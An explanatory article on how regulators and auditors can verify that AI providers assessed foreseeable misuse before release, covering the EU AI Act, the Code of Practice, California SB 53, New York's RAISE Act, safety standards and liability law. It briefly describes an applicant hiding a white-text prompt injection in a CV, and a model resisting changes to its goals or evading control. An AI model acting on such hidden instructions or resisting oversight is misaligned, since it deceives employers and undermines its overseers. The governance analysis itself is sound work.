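# How to verify that foreseeable misuse of an AI system was assessed before release

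## What does it mean to verify a duty to assess foreseeable misuse?

Reasonably foreseeable misuse, a term from product-safety regulation, means using a product outside its intended purpose in a way its maker could have expected. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to work out what harm such misuse of certain AI systems could do, and to take steps against it, before the systems go on sale. Much of this work happens inside the company, so regulators, customers and people affected by the system see little of it. They still have to decide whether the company did the work and whether it did it well enough.

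### Misuse, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Act's own definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A provider is the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. An organisation that then uses the system in its work is a deployer. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. Misuse is use outside that purpose, and it falls under the Act's definition when it may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that one could reasonably foresee. (Where "reasonably" draws the line is a separate matter, with its own legal tests.)

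A fictional company sells employers a system for screening CVs. An employer uploads a job advertisement and the applications received. The system scores each CV from 0 to 100 for fit with the job and writes a short summary of the applicant's career, with dates. The instructions give its purpose as ranking the applications for one advertised vacancy so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview. The company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act lists systems for filtering job applications, including CV screening, as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) record that the start of the duties for systems on that list has been postponed to 2 December 2027.

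Suppose that a recruiter at one customer has to cut a department by a fifth. She uploads the CVs of the current staff and uses the scores to choose whom to dismiss. At another customer, a manager sees two years without a job in a career summary and concludes that the applicant has been ill. Elsewhere, an applicant adds an instruction to his CV to give him the top score, in white text on a white background. A human reader will miss it, but the system will read it.

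Each of these is a misuse type, an entry in a list of misuses. Each entry states who does what with the system and what harm follows. The people involved differ in intent. The applicant means to deceive. The recruiter also acts deliberately, though she may believe that a number is fairer than her own preferences. The manager may hardly notice that he has drawn a conclusion. All three count because misuse can be intentional or unintentional, according to a note in the draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC, which are European standards bodies, are drafting the standard at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act. Its wording may still change. The German consultation on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft by DIN, the German standards institute.

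*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a mistake similar to the manager's. An employer has an accurate forecast of how long applicants stay in a job, takes a low figure as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects them. The forecast's accuracy doesn't justify that conclusion, since people also leave jobs because of working conditions or better offers. A gap in a CV is similarly ambiguous, as it may be due to illness, caring for a small child, studying for a degree or an employer's bankruptcy.

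A provider partly determines what counts as misuse, because it writes the statement of purpose. But the European Commission's draft interpretation, which would not bind a court, is that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote them. By the same reasoning, if the CV company's brochure shows a manager ranking existing staff, the recruiter's use starts to look like part of the intended purpose. A checker therefore has to read the marketing as well as the manual to establish what counts as misuse.

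The remaining terms describe what misuse can lead to. *AI Risk Management* defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. In the manager's case, the hazard is a summary that makes gaps conspicuous. A hazardous situation arises when somebody with a gap applies to an employer where such a manager reads the summaries. The harm is interference with the applicant's privacy or right to equal treatment, and it can occur even if the applicant loses nothing and never learns of it. The draft gives the example of covert surveillance, which can interfere with privacy even when its target never finds out.

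Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the draft does not require a number for severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider puts safeguards in place. According to the German engineering association VDE, the standard ranks safe design first among safeguards, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The CV company could drop dates from the summaries, restrict who sees them, or print a warning in the manual. The residual risk is that some managers will still open the original CV and count the months.

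These definitions are still changing. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a companion draft on quality management, counts damage to property or the environment as a harm in its own right. The risk-management draft of May 2026 counts such damage only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. The difference matters little for a CV screener, but it changes which misuses belong on the list for a system that controls machinery.

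### Verification and assessment

The CEN-CENELEC risk-management draft defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that something meets a specified requirement, a definition adapted from the general quality standard ISO 9000. Objective evidence is data that support the existence or truth of something. It can come from inspecting, testing, redoing a calculation or reading documents. The companion draft defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is both stated and obligatory. A checker therefore has nothing to verify unless someone has stated a requirement.

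*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification from assessment. Assessment means finding out what a system can do, how well it performs and what effects it may have on society. Verification means checking whether the system complies with a particular requirement, or whether a particular claim about it is true. In the paper's example, working out what data a model was trained on is assessment, while checking a claim that a given model was trained on a given dataset is verification.

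With the CV screener, an engineer who feeds the system five hundred CVs with hidden instructions and counts how many rise in the ranking is assessing the system. An auditor who sets out to confirm or refute the company's statement that it ran such a test before release is verifying. The auditor may repeat part of the test, but she does so to find out what the company did.

Reuel and colleagues apply their scheme to data, computing hardware, models and deployment. They leave out organisational processes as a separate target because they consider the difficulties there mostly non-technical. But a misuse assessment is an organisational process, in which people hold meetings, draw up lists, argue about what customers might do and write some of it down. The distinction still holds, but a verifier has to check this human work as well as the system's behaviour, and better tools for inspecting models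 will help with only part of that.

### Three claims in one

A provider that declares "we have assessed foreseeable misuse and the system is fit for release" makes three claims: that it carried out an assessment (the occurrence claim), that the assessment's list of misuses was good enough (the adequacy claim), and that the remaining risk is low enough to justify release (the acceptability claim). Each claim needs its own evidence. Mukundan and colleagues argue similarly that, in hiring systems, proof that a forecast is accurate does not establish what the forecast reveals about a person or whether the employer may act on it.

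**Occurrence.** The evidence that an assessment took place is mostly records. The draft standard uses the term "risk management file" for the records and other documents that risk management produces. For the CV company, the file would hold a dated list of misuses, a test plan, test reports and the names of the people who took part. A checker can compare the dates with the release date and interview the people named. A company can fabricate the file, but its contents would have to match what those people say.

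It is harder to verify that the file describes the product on sale. Suppose the company replaces the language model inside its screener a week before release. Its careful tests of hidden instructions were then run on a system that no employer will use. Reuel and colleagues list it as an open question how to confirm that the version an auditor examined is the version in use. In one possible scheme they outline, the provider loads the whole system onto secured hardware. When the audit is over, the hardware issues a certificate of exactly what the auditor examined, which goes into a public registry. Users can later request a certificate with each output and compare the two. The scheme needs a lot of extra computation, and providers may change their systems more often than anyone audits them.

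**Adequacy.** Imagine that the file is in perfect order. It lists forty misuse types, among them the recruiter's dismissals and the applicant's hidden text, but the manager who guesses at illness is missing. One way to express the shortfall is coverage, the share of relevant misuse types that the assessment examined:

coverage = relevant misuse types examined ÷ all relevant misuse types

A checker can read the forty entries and strike out any that are irrelevant, but she has no document that gives the total number of foreseeable misuses. If she happens to think of the manager, she has shown that the list is incomplete, and if that misuse was foreseeable, she may have refuted the claim that the assessment was adequate. If she thinks of nothing, she cannot easily tell whether the list is complete or she has failed to imagine what is missing. No fixed number of such failed attempts will establish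 that the assessment was adequate.

Technical testing has the same limitation. According to Reuel and colleagues, it is an open problem to determine whether an evaluation has found all, or even most, of a system's vulnerabilities. When a model does not misbehave in a test, either it cannot misbehave in that way or the test was too weak to bring the behaviour out. Tests of behaviour therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Testing every possible input is infeasible, even when inputs are short. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or fragments of words), which allows about 10⁹⁴ different inputs just twenty tokens long. By comparison, one estimate of the number of particles in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰. Longer inputs, such as a CV with hundreds of words, allow far more possibilities.

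Even a test of every possible input would miss two of the three misuses, because the fault lies in what people do with the output. When the recruiter uploads her colleagues' CVs, the system receives ordinary CVs and returns ordinary scores. When the manager draws his conclusion, the summary in front of him may be correct in every detail. Testing the software could detect only the hidden text.

A checker can more easily confirm that the provider followed a specified procedure for drawing up its list. This is verification in the strict sense, and it is useful, but it doesn't show that the procedure was adequate. The companion draft from CEN-CENELEC uses a separate term, validation, for verification in which the requirements themselves are adequate for the intended purpose. Its example is a method for measuring nitrogen in water. Even a laboratory that follows the method perfectly would still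 need to validate it for human blood serum. Similarly, a procedure for listing misuses that works for power tools may need validation before anyone relies on it for software that reads CVs.

An adequate assessment need not be complete. The duty covers only misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee, so a provider that misses something outlandish has not breached it. This limit makes the duty possible to fulfil. It also means that verifiers must measure coverage against a disputed number of foreseeable misuses rather than an unknown number of possible ones, which is the main reason adequacy is the hardest of the three claims to verify.

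**Acceptability.** The checker needs an estimate of the residual risk and a threshold to compare it with. Suppose the CV company estimates that one customer in fifty would use the scores to decide whom to dismiss. It then restricts the system to CVs submitted through the vacancy's own application form, and estimates that the figure falls to one in a thousand. A checker can test whether the restriction works, review the reasoning behind both estimates, and compare the result with the company's criterion for acceptable risk. However, the company sets that criterion itself. *AI Risk Management* requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

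That threshold matters because a provider may not place a system on the market if its overall residual risk is unacceptable, as VDE points out. Many methods exist for setting an acceptable level of residual risk for health and safety, but methods are lacking in other areas, according to StandICT.eu, a website on standardisation. Most of what can go wrong with a CV screener falls in those other areas, specifically privacy and equal treatment. The draft standard ties acceptable risk to the current values of society, which testing the software cannot measure.

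Acceptability also depends on adequacy. A misuse that is missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate of overall risk, so a provider that never thought of the manager will report a lower figure than one that did. Adequacy does not depend on acceptability, since an excellent list may well lead to the conclusion that the product should stay off the market.

### Before release and after harm

Much of this would be easier if the checker could wait until after release. Suppose that an employee whom the recruiter dismissed goes to court. The court has a particular event to examine and may also have records of use. Reuel and colleagues note that user logs and audit trails can matter to the outcome of such cases. A draft standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would require logs from which an authority can reconstruct whether a system was working within its intended purpose.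 With that material, the court can focus on one use and ask whether the provider could have foreseen that employers would use the scores for dismissals, and whether it assessed that use. Before release there is no event and no customer's log, so the checker has to consider the whole range of what employers and applicants might do.

If judgment waits until after the harm, somebody has already lost a job. Harms of this kind may also never be judged at all. The applicant whom the manager took to be ill receives the same rejection as everyone else. He doesn't know what the manager concluded, so he has no reason to complain, and no court hears of it.

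A check before release cannot replace what people learn later. According to a note in CEN's logging draft, providers have not necessarily identified every risk by the time a system reaches the market, and the logs exist partly for that reason. But an early check records which misuses the provider had listed before anyone knew which would matter, and a later inquiry may struggle to recover that. Once the dismissed employee has sued, the company has a strong motive to say it had considered her case all along.

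## Which laws require the assessment, and what must be done before release?

The European Union's AI Act sets one duty for high-risk systems, such as the CV screener, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York regulate only the largest models, and their laws mainly concern what a developer must publish. A checker can verify only stated requirements, so what can be checked depends largely on how each law words its duty.

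### High-risk systems under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up a risk management process, document it and keep it running throughout the product's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose (Article 9(2)(a)). It then estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse (point (b)). Monitoring after sale may reveal further risks (point (c)). Finally, point (d) requires the provider to adopt measures against the risks it identified under point (a).

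For the CV screener, point (a) would cover a scoring model that marks down applicants with foreign degrees. Point (b) covers the recruiter who uses it to choose whom to dismiss and the applicant who hides an instruction in white text. It also covers misuse that occurs without anyone making a new decision, because misuse under Article 3(13) can result from interaction with other systems. For example, the screener was meant to help a recruiter decide whom to interview, but a customer's personnel software might automatically reject everyone who scores below 60, with no recruiter looking at the applications.

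The measures must reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Safe design comes first, as in the draft standard, and the provider must take it as far as technically feasible. The provider must also consider what knowledge and experience it can expect of a deployer, so the CV company can't assume that every recruiter understands what a score of 71 means.

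Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. Suppose the company decides in March that at least nine in ten suitable applicants should rank in the top half, and runs the test in April. A checker can confirm from the dates that the company did not adjust the threshold to fit the result. But Article 9(8) requires thresholds appropriate to the intended purpose and contains no matching rule for misuse. A duty to test how the screener handles hidden text would most plausibly come from Article 9(6), which requires testing to identify the best safeguards and to ensure that the system meets the other requirements for high-risk systems. If the company relies on a filter for hidden text, it will struggle to justify that choice without testing the filter.

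Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. Using the screener for dismissals counts, since the company can restrict it to CVs that arrive through a vacancy's application form. The manager who opens the original CV and counts the missing months is a harder case, because no change to the software will stop him, though a warning in the manual might. The duty covers almost every misuse if any warning is enough, since a provider can always print one, but it excludes many if the warning must have a real prospect of working.

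This limit makes checking harder, because a risk that the provider has excluded may leave no trace in the file. The provider must identify a misuse before it can conclude that it has no way to reduce it, but Article 9 does not expressly require a list of the misuses it excluded. The preamble comes closest to requiring one. Under *Recital 65*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, providers should document and explain their choice of measures and, where relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders. That gives a checker good reason to ask which misuses the provider excluded.

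Under the same recital, providers need not give a system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider doing so. The CV company could instead strip white text from each file before the language model reads it.

### The missing duty to look for misuse

Read literally, Article 9(2) requires a provider to identify risks from the intended use only, but to evaluate risks from misuse as well. The measures in point (d) apply to the risks from the identification step. A provider that followed the text exactly would therefore have to estimate the risks of misuses it was never required to identify, and would have no express duty under point (d) to act on the result.

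In some cases this makes little difference. The career summaries make gaps conspicuous even when everybody uses the screener properly, so the company can find that hazard under point (a). But an analysis of the intended use may never reveal the risk of dismissals, because nobody's existing job is at stake when employers upload only job applications.

The broader reading, that the provider must also search for misuses and act on them, is probably right. A provider can't evaluate a risk it hasn't identified. Article 9(5) requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable, and its rule on safe design covers risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2 as a whole, including point (b). Recital 65 also links both the identification and mitigation of risks to the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

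A provider that listed few misuses would still have an argument, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot add a duty that its articles lack. The drafters also wrote "pursuant to point (a)", and they tied other parts of Article 9 to the intended purpose alone, including the paragraph on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups.

This gives a checker the weakest legal basis where she most needs one, which is when a company has no method for finding misuses. The text explicitly requires the company to identify risks under intended use, but it only requires the company to evaluate misuses, so she has to argue that the duty to evaluate them implies a duty to search for them. Under this text, she can fairly easily establish that an evaluation took place, but it is harder to establish that the list of misuses it covered was adequate.

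### When Article 9 applies

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026 also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Article 9 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Of the high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring fall under the earlier date, and robot-assisted surgery falls under the later one.

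The duty doesn't apply to systems already on sale when it begins, unless their design later changes significantly. If the CV company launches its screener in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without an Article 9 assessment. Replacing the language model inside would probably count as a significant change. An employer who buys a screener in 2029 therefore can't assume that anyone assessed it under Article 9 just because it is on the market. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

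The amending law also reduced how far Article 9 applies directly to physical products. It moved machinery to a group of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and it empowered the European Commission to write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules instead. The Commission may also limit how Article 9 applies to certain other products, such as those with their own equally strong safety legislation. Anyone checking such a product first has to find out which law contains the duty.

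One provision on foreseeable misuse already applies. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from placing on the market certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material and any system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it, if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. The safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, which according to the law's recitals includes foreseeable attempts to get around them.

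The ban does not itself require an assessment file, but the provider of an image generator can hardly know whether its product is legal without studying how users might defeat its filters. The narrow subject also makes checking easier than under Article 9. The checker does not need a complete list of misuses, since the law has named the harm and she can try to produce it. (For child sexual abuse material she needs a defence under national law, and the recitals mention legitimate red-teaming and evaluation as an example.)

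### Models with no single intended purpose

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The CV screener might run on one. Article 55 of the Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

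These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it cause harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Article 55 sets no deadline for completing the evaluation, but under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should carry out the necessary evaluations in particular before the model first goes on the market.

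Article 55 does not use the word "misuse". Article 3(13) defines misuse of AI systems, which are finished products, as use that departs from their intended purpose. The CV screener's purpose fits in one sentence, and choosing whom to dismiss is clearly outside it. But the provider of a general-purpose model might state its purpose as "assisting users with text, code and analysis", which would cover both ranking staff for dismissal and writing a program that breaks into a hospital's computers.

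The provider could instead define misuse as whatever its terms of use forbid. That would give the checker a written list, but it would also let the provider shorten the assessment by forbidding less. A description of the forbidden act also does not separate legitimate requests from malicious ones, because a security engineer who asks a model to find weaknesses in her employer's software may type exactly what an attacker would.

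The law therefore starts from the harm, whether or not the user departed from anyone's intentions. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. But this approach leaves out smaller harms. An employer who asks a general chatbot whom to dismiss may cause the same injustice as the recruiter with the screener, yet Article 55 requires the model's provider to consider it only if harm of that kind could become systemic.

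### How the Code of Practice identifies risks

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should find these risks. The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way, and a provider that signs it can use it to show compliance. A provider that neither signs the Code nor follows a European harmonised standard has to satisfy the European Commission that its own method is adequate. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting group wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

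Every signatory must assess four risks for every model in this class:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

The Code's weapons and cyberattack entries cover misuse in the everyday sense, and both include models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors. Manipulation can also be misuse when a person directs it. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, since it may come from the model's own tendencies, such as resisting attempts to change its goals.

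The signatory must then list other risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, working from the five areas in the Act's definition. The Code gives examples to draw on, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination and concentration of power. The signatory must consider what it knows about the model and similar models, including incidents and near misses, along with information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also gathers information that is not specific to any one model, for example from research literature, incident databases or interviews with experts and ordinary people.

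Next, the signatory examines the nature and possible sources of each risk on the list. The sources include the model's capabilities, its access to tools, the number and motivation of people who might misuse it, and its use for tasks to which it is not suited. The signatory uses this analysis to decide which of the listed risks are systemic, then writes scenarios of how the harm from each systemic risk might come about.

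A checker can verify much of this as procedure, by confirming that the four mandatory risks are in the file and asking the signatory to show which databases it searched and whom it interviewed. The open search is harder to judge, because the Code prescribes the kinds of information to consider but not how many scenarios to cover or when the search has gone far enough. The signatory can also drop a risk at the last step by deciding that it is not systemic.

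The signatory must complete this process, including analyzing each risk and deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it places the model on the market. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report by then. The report describes how the signatory searched for risks beyond the four, what it assumed about how people would use the model, and why it considers the risk acceptable.

The full report may arrive up to 15 business days after the deadline if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out how the signatory identified its risks. The AI Office may therefore learn why a company considers its model acceptable three weeks before it can see which risks the company looked for,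 and the public may already be using the model by then.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million, have heavier duties.

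These developers must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

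California's definition seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model and approves each step, because a human is overseeing it. The cyberattack entry in the EU's Code has no condition about human oversight. A developer could therefore be required to assess this scenario in Europe but legally leave it out of its Californian assessment.

SB 53 also does not prescribe an assessment method. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it assesses whether a model has reached them and how it uses outside assessors. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The report must also state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A reader could derive a list of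 misuses from those statements, but the developer does not have to assess those misuses.

A checker can therefore compare what the developer did with what its framework promised, but only as far as the published summaries allow, and the developer may redact these to protect trade secrets or security. The checker also learns little from the comparison if the framework promises little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance even with those promises.

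New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles the Californian law. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws define catastrophic risk the same way and set the same deadline for the transparency report. They also require identical frameworks, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

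The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it only to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A single vague paragraph on capability thresholds would therefore be easier to fault in New York. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before they operate in New York, but the required details are names, addresses, owners and contact persons, none of which concern misuse.

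Colorado's AI Act is closer in subject to the CV screener because it regulates high-risk systems with a focus on algorithmic discrimination. Alston & Bird, writing before New York's amendment, gave 30 June as the Colorado act's scheduled start. The date or the act itself may have changed since, so a provider with customers in Colorado needs to check the current statute.

| Law | Who must comply | Harms covered | Wording on foresight | Deadline | Who receives the assessment |
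|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | "Reasonably foreseeable" risks and misuse | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | Article 9 names no recipient; technical documentation must let authorities and outside assessment bodies judge compliance |
| AI Act, Article 5 ban on intimate and child abuse imagery | Providers of any AI system that can generate it | Intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | "Reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" | Before sale, since 2 December 2026 | The ban itself requires no report |
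| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code binds only signatories | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", or impact due to reach | Code: assessment before release; full report by release or, with an interim report, up to 15 business days later | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
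| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Summary before or at release, since 1 January 2026 | The public, through the developer's website |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same as California | Same as California | Summary before or at release, from 1 January 2027 | The public, through the developer's website |

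## When is a misuse reasonably foreseeable?

The AI Act took the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse from product safety, where engineers have worked with it for decades. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of safety standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery, and ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, define it in almost the same words.

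The Act expands the definition to include misuse that results from interaction with other systems, and replaces "readily predictable" with "reasonably foreseeable". This new wording makes the definition partly circular, because it defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in terms of reasonably foreseeable behaviour, so the older standards are still the best guide to what the phrase means in practice.

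### Misuse in product safety

Suppose a metal press has a guard that stops the machine when opened. Sheets jam several times an hour, and each time the operator has to open the guard, clear the jam and restart. After a week he tapes down the switch so that the press keeps running with the guard open. The manual forbids this, but under ISO 12100 the designer should still plan for it. The standard's examples of foreseeable misuse include carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, and behaviour that comes from pressure to keep a machine running or from choosing the easiest way to do a task.

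ISO 14119, a companion standard on guards, has designers examine why operators would benefit from bypassing a guard, for instance because they can't clean or adjust the machine while the guard is shut. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines. A designer who knew that figure could reasonably have foreseen that an operator might tape down a guard's switch.

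ISO 14971 adds that the relevant users include lay people and professionals. The draft European standard for the AI Act follows it closely. According to a note in *AI Risk Management*, foreseeable human behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users". For the CV screener, that means the owner of a small firm who has never hired anyone, as well as the trained recruiter. The definition refers to human behaviour in general, so it also covers the applicant who hides text in his CV, even though he may not be a user.

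### Misuse in liability law

Courts face a similar question in product-liability cases, after someone has been hurt. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and the details vary. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that does not bind courts, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Sellers don't have to guard against every conceivable misuse. When a buyer's misuse was foreseeable, many states allow the claim but reduce the damages if the buyer was careless.

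Two cases show how courts have decided whether a misuse was foreseeable. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver drove a Ford at more than 100 miles per hour on tyres that were unsafe for sustained driving above 85. A federal appeals court upheld Ford's liability for failing to warn, partly because Ford had marketed the car on its performance. In *Daniell v. Ford* (1984), a woman had shut herself in a car trunk to end her life, changed her mind and could not get out. The court held that this use of a trunk was unforeseeable. But children also became trapped in trunks, and some died. The hazard was much the same in 1984, but far more people knew of it by 2001, when US rules began requiring new cars with a trunk to have a release inside it.

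Negligent entrustment, another US doctrine, applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it. Reason (2026) describes a suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI owed a duty of care to her and other "foreseeable victims" of harassment by a ChatGPT user. A claim like this can rest on what a company learned about one customer, but an assessment before release has to consider types of customers because nobody has used the product yet.

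The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products, including software and AI systems, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. According to the directive's preamble, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court may reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault, but not merely because a third party contributed to the harm.

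The directive would offer little help to people harmed by the CV screener. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The employee who loses her job over a score would have to rely on other law, such as employment or equality law. The directive does give providers of AI systems that can injure people a further reason to do the assessment properly, because courts must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Article 9 may count as such a requirement.

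### Four questions for a checker

These laws and standards give no formula for foreseeability, but a checker can turn their reasoning into four questions about any misuse missing from a provider's list.

The best evidence that a misuse is foreseeable is that it has already happened with a similar system, because a developer can't then claim that nobody could have imagined it. In 2021 the payments company Xsolla dismissed about 150 people after software had analysed their activity at work. The CV company should therefore expect a customer to use its scores for dismissals, although its software measures something different from Xsolla's.

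**Do competitors or public taxonomies list it?** A taxonomy is a fixed, organised list of kinds of misuse or harm. The security organisation OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The applicant's white text is an example of prompt injection. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes both recruitment and decisions to end employment, so a provider that used the list to learn that its recruitment product is high-risk has also read about dismissals.

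A misuse is more foreseeable when the system's measured abilities make it easy. For example, a CV screener may accept any CV and return a score within seconds. A recruiter then needs no special skill to use it on a colleague instead of an applicant. The company can also measure how often instructions hidden in a CV raise its score. If they succeed in four tests out of ten, the company can't reasonably treat the trick as far-fetched.

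**Does someone gain from it?** The applicant may get an interview, and the recruiter gets a number she can show anyone who asks why she chose these people. Misuse is more predictable when the motive recurs every working day, as with the taped switch, than when it depends on rare malice.

All four answers are yes for the hidden text and the dismissals, but they conflict for the manager who reads a gap in a CV as illness. The first two are no if the company finds no such case in incident databases, and if the taxonomies it consults cover sensitive facts that a model infers but not those that a reader infers from a model's accurate summary. The other two are still yes, because the system makes the inference easy by putting the dates side by side, and a manager who wants to avoid paying sick leave has a reason to draw it.

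The yes answers should prevail here because a rejected applicant never learns what the manager concluded, so this misuse could be common without anyone reporting it. An empty incident database is therefore weak evidence about private judgments like the manager's, though it is good evidence about events people notice, such as exploding batteries.

The answers can also conflict in the other direction. People have used chatbots to write malicious software, public lists of misuses include it, and criminals profit from it. But if the CV screener can return only a score and a short career summary, it is almost useless for writing such software. The company can then dismiss this misuse in a sentence, provided that it has tested whether the limit on outputs holds. The checker has to consider how much each answer matters for the misuse in question, because counting the yes answers would give the wrong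 result in both cases.

### Hindsight bias

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57%, although they were supposed to judge from the same passage.

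Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect on a legal judgment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). In their scenario, a city owned a drawbridge that could become blocked and cause a flood. The city could pay someone to watch the bridge through the winter, and this precaution was justified if the probability of a flood was above 10%. One group of participants considered, as if at a hearing beforehand, whether the city should take the precaution. A second group had the same background information but also knew that a flood had occurred, and considered, as if at a trial, whether the city had been negligent not to take it.

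In the first group, 24% thought that the city should pay for the watch, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not doing so. A third group also knew about the flood and was explicitly told to guard against hindsight, but 56% still found the city negligent.

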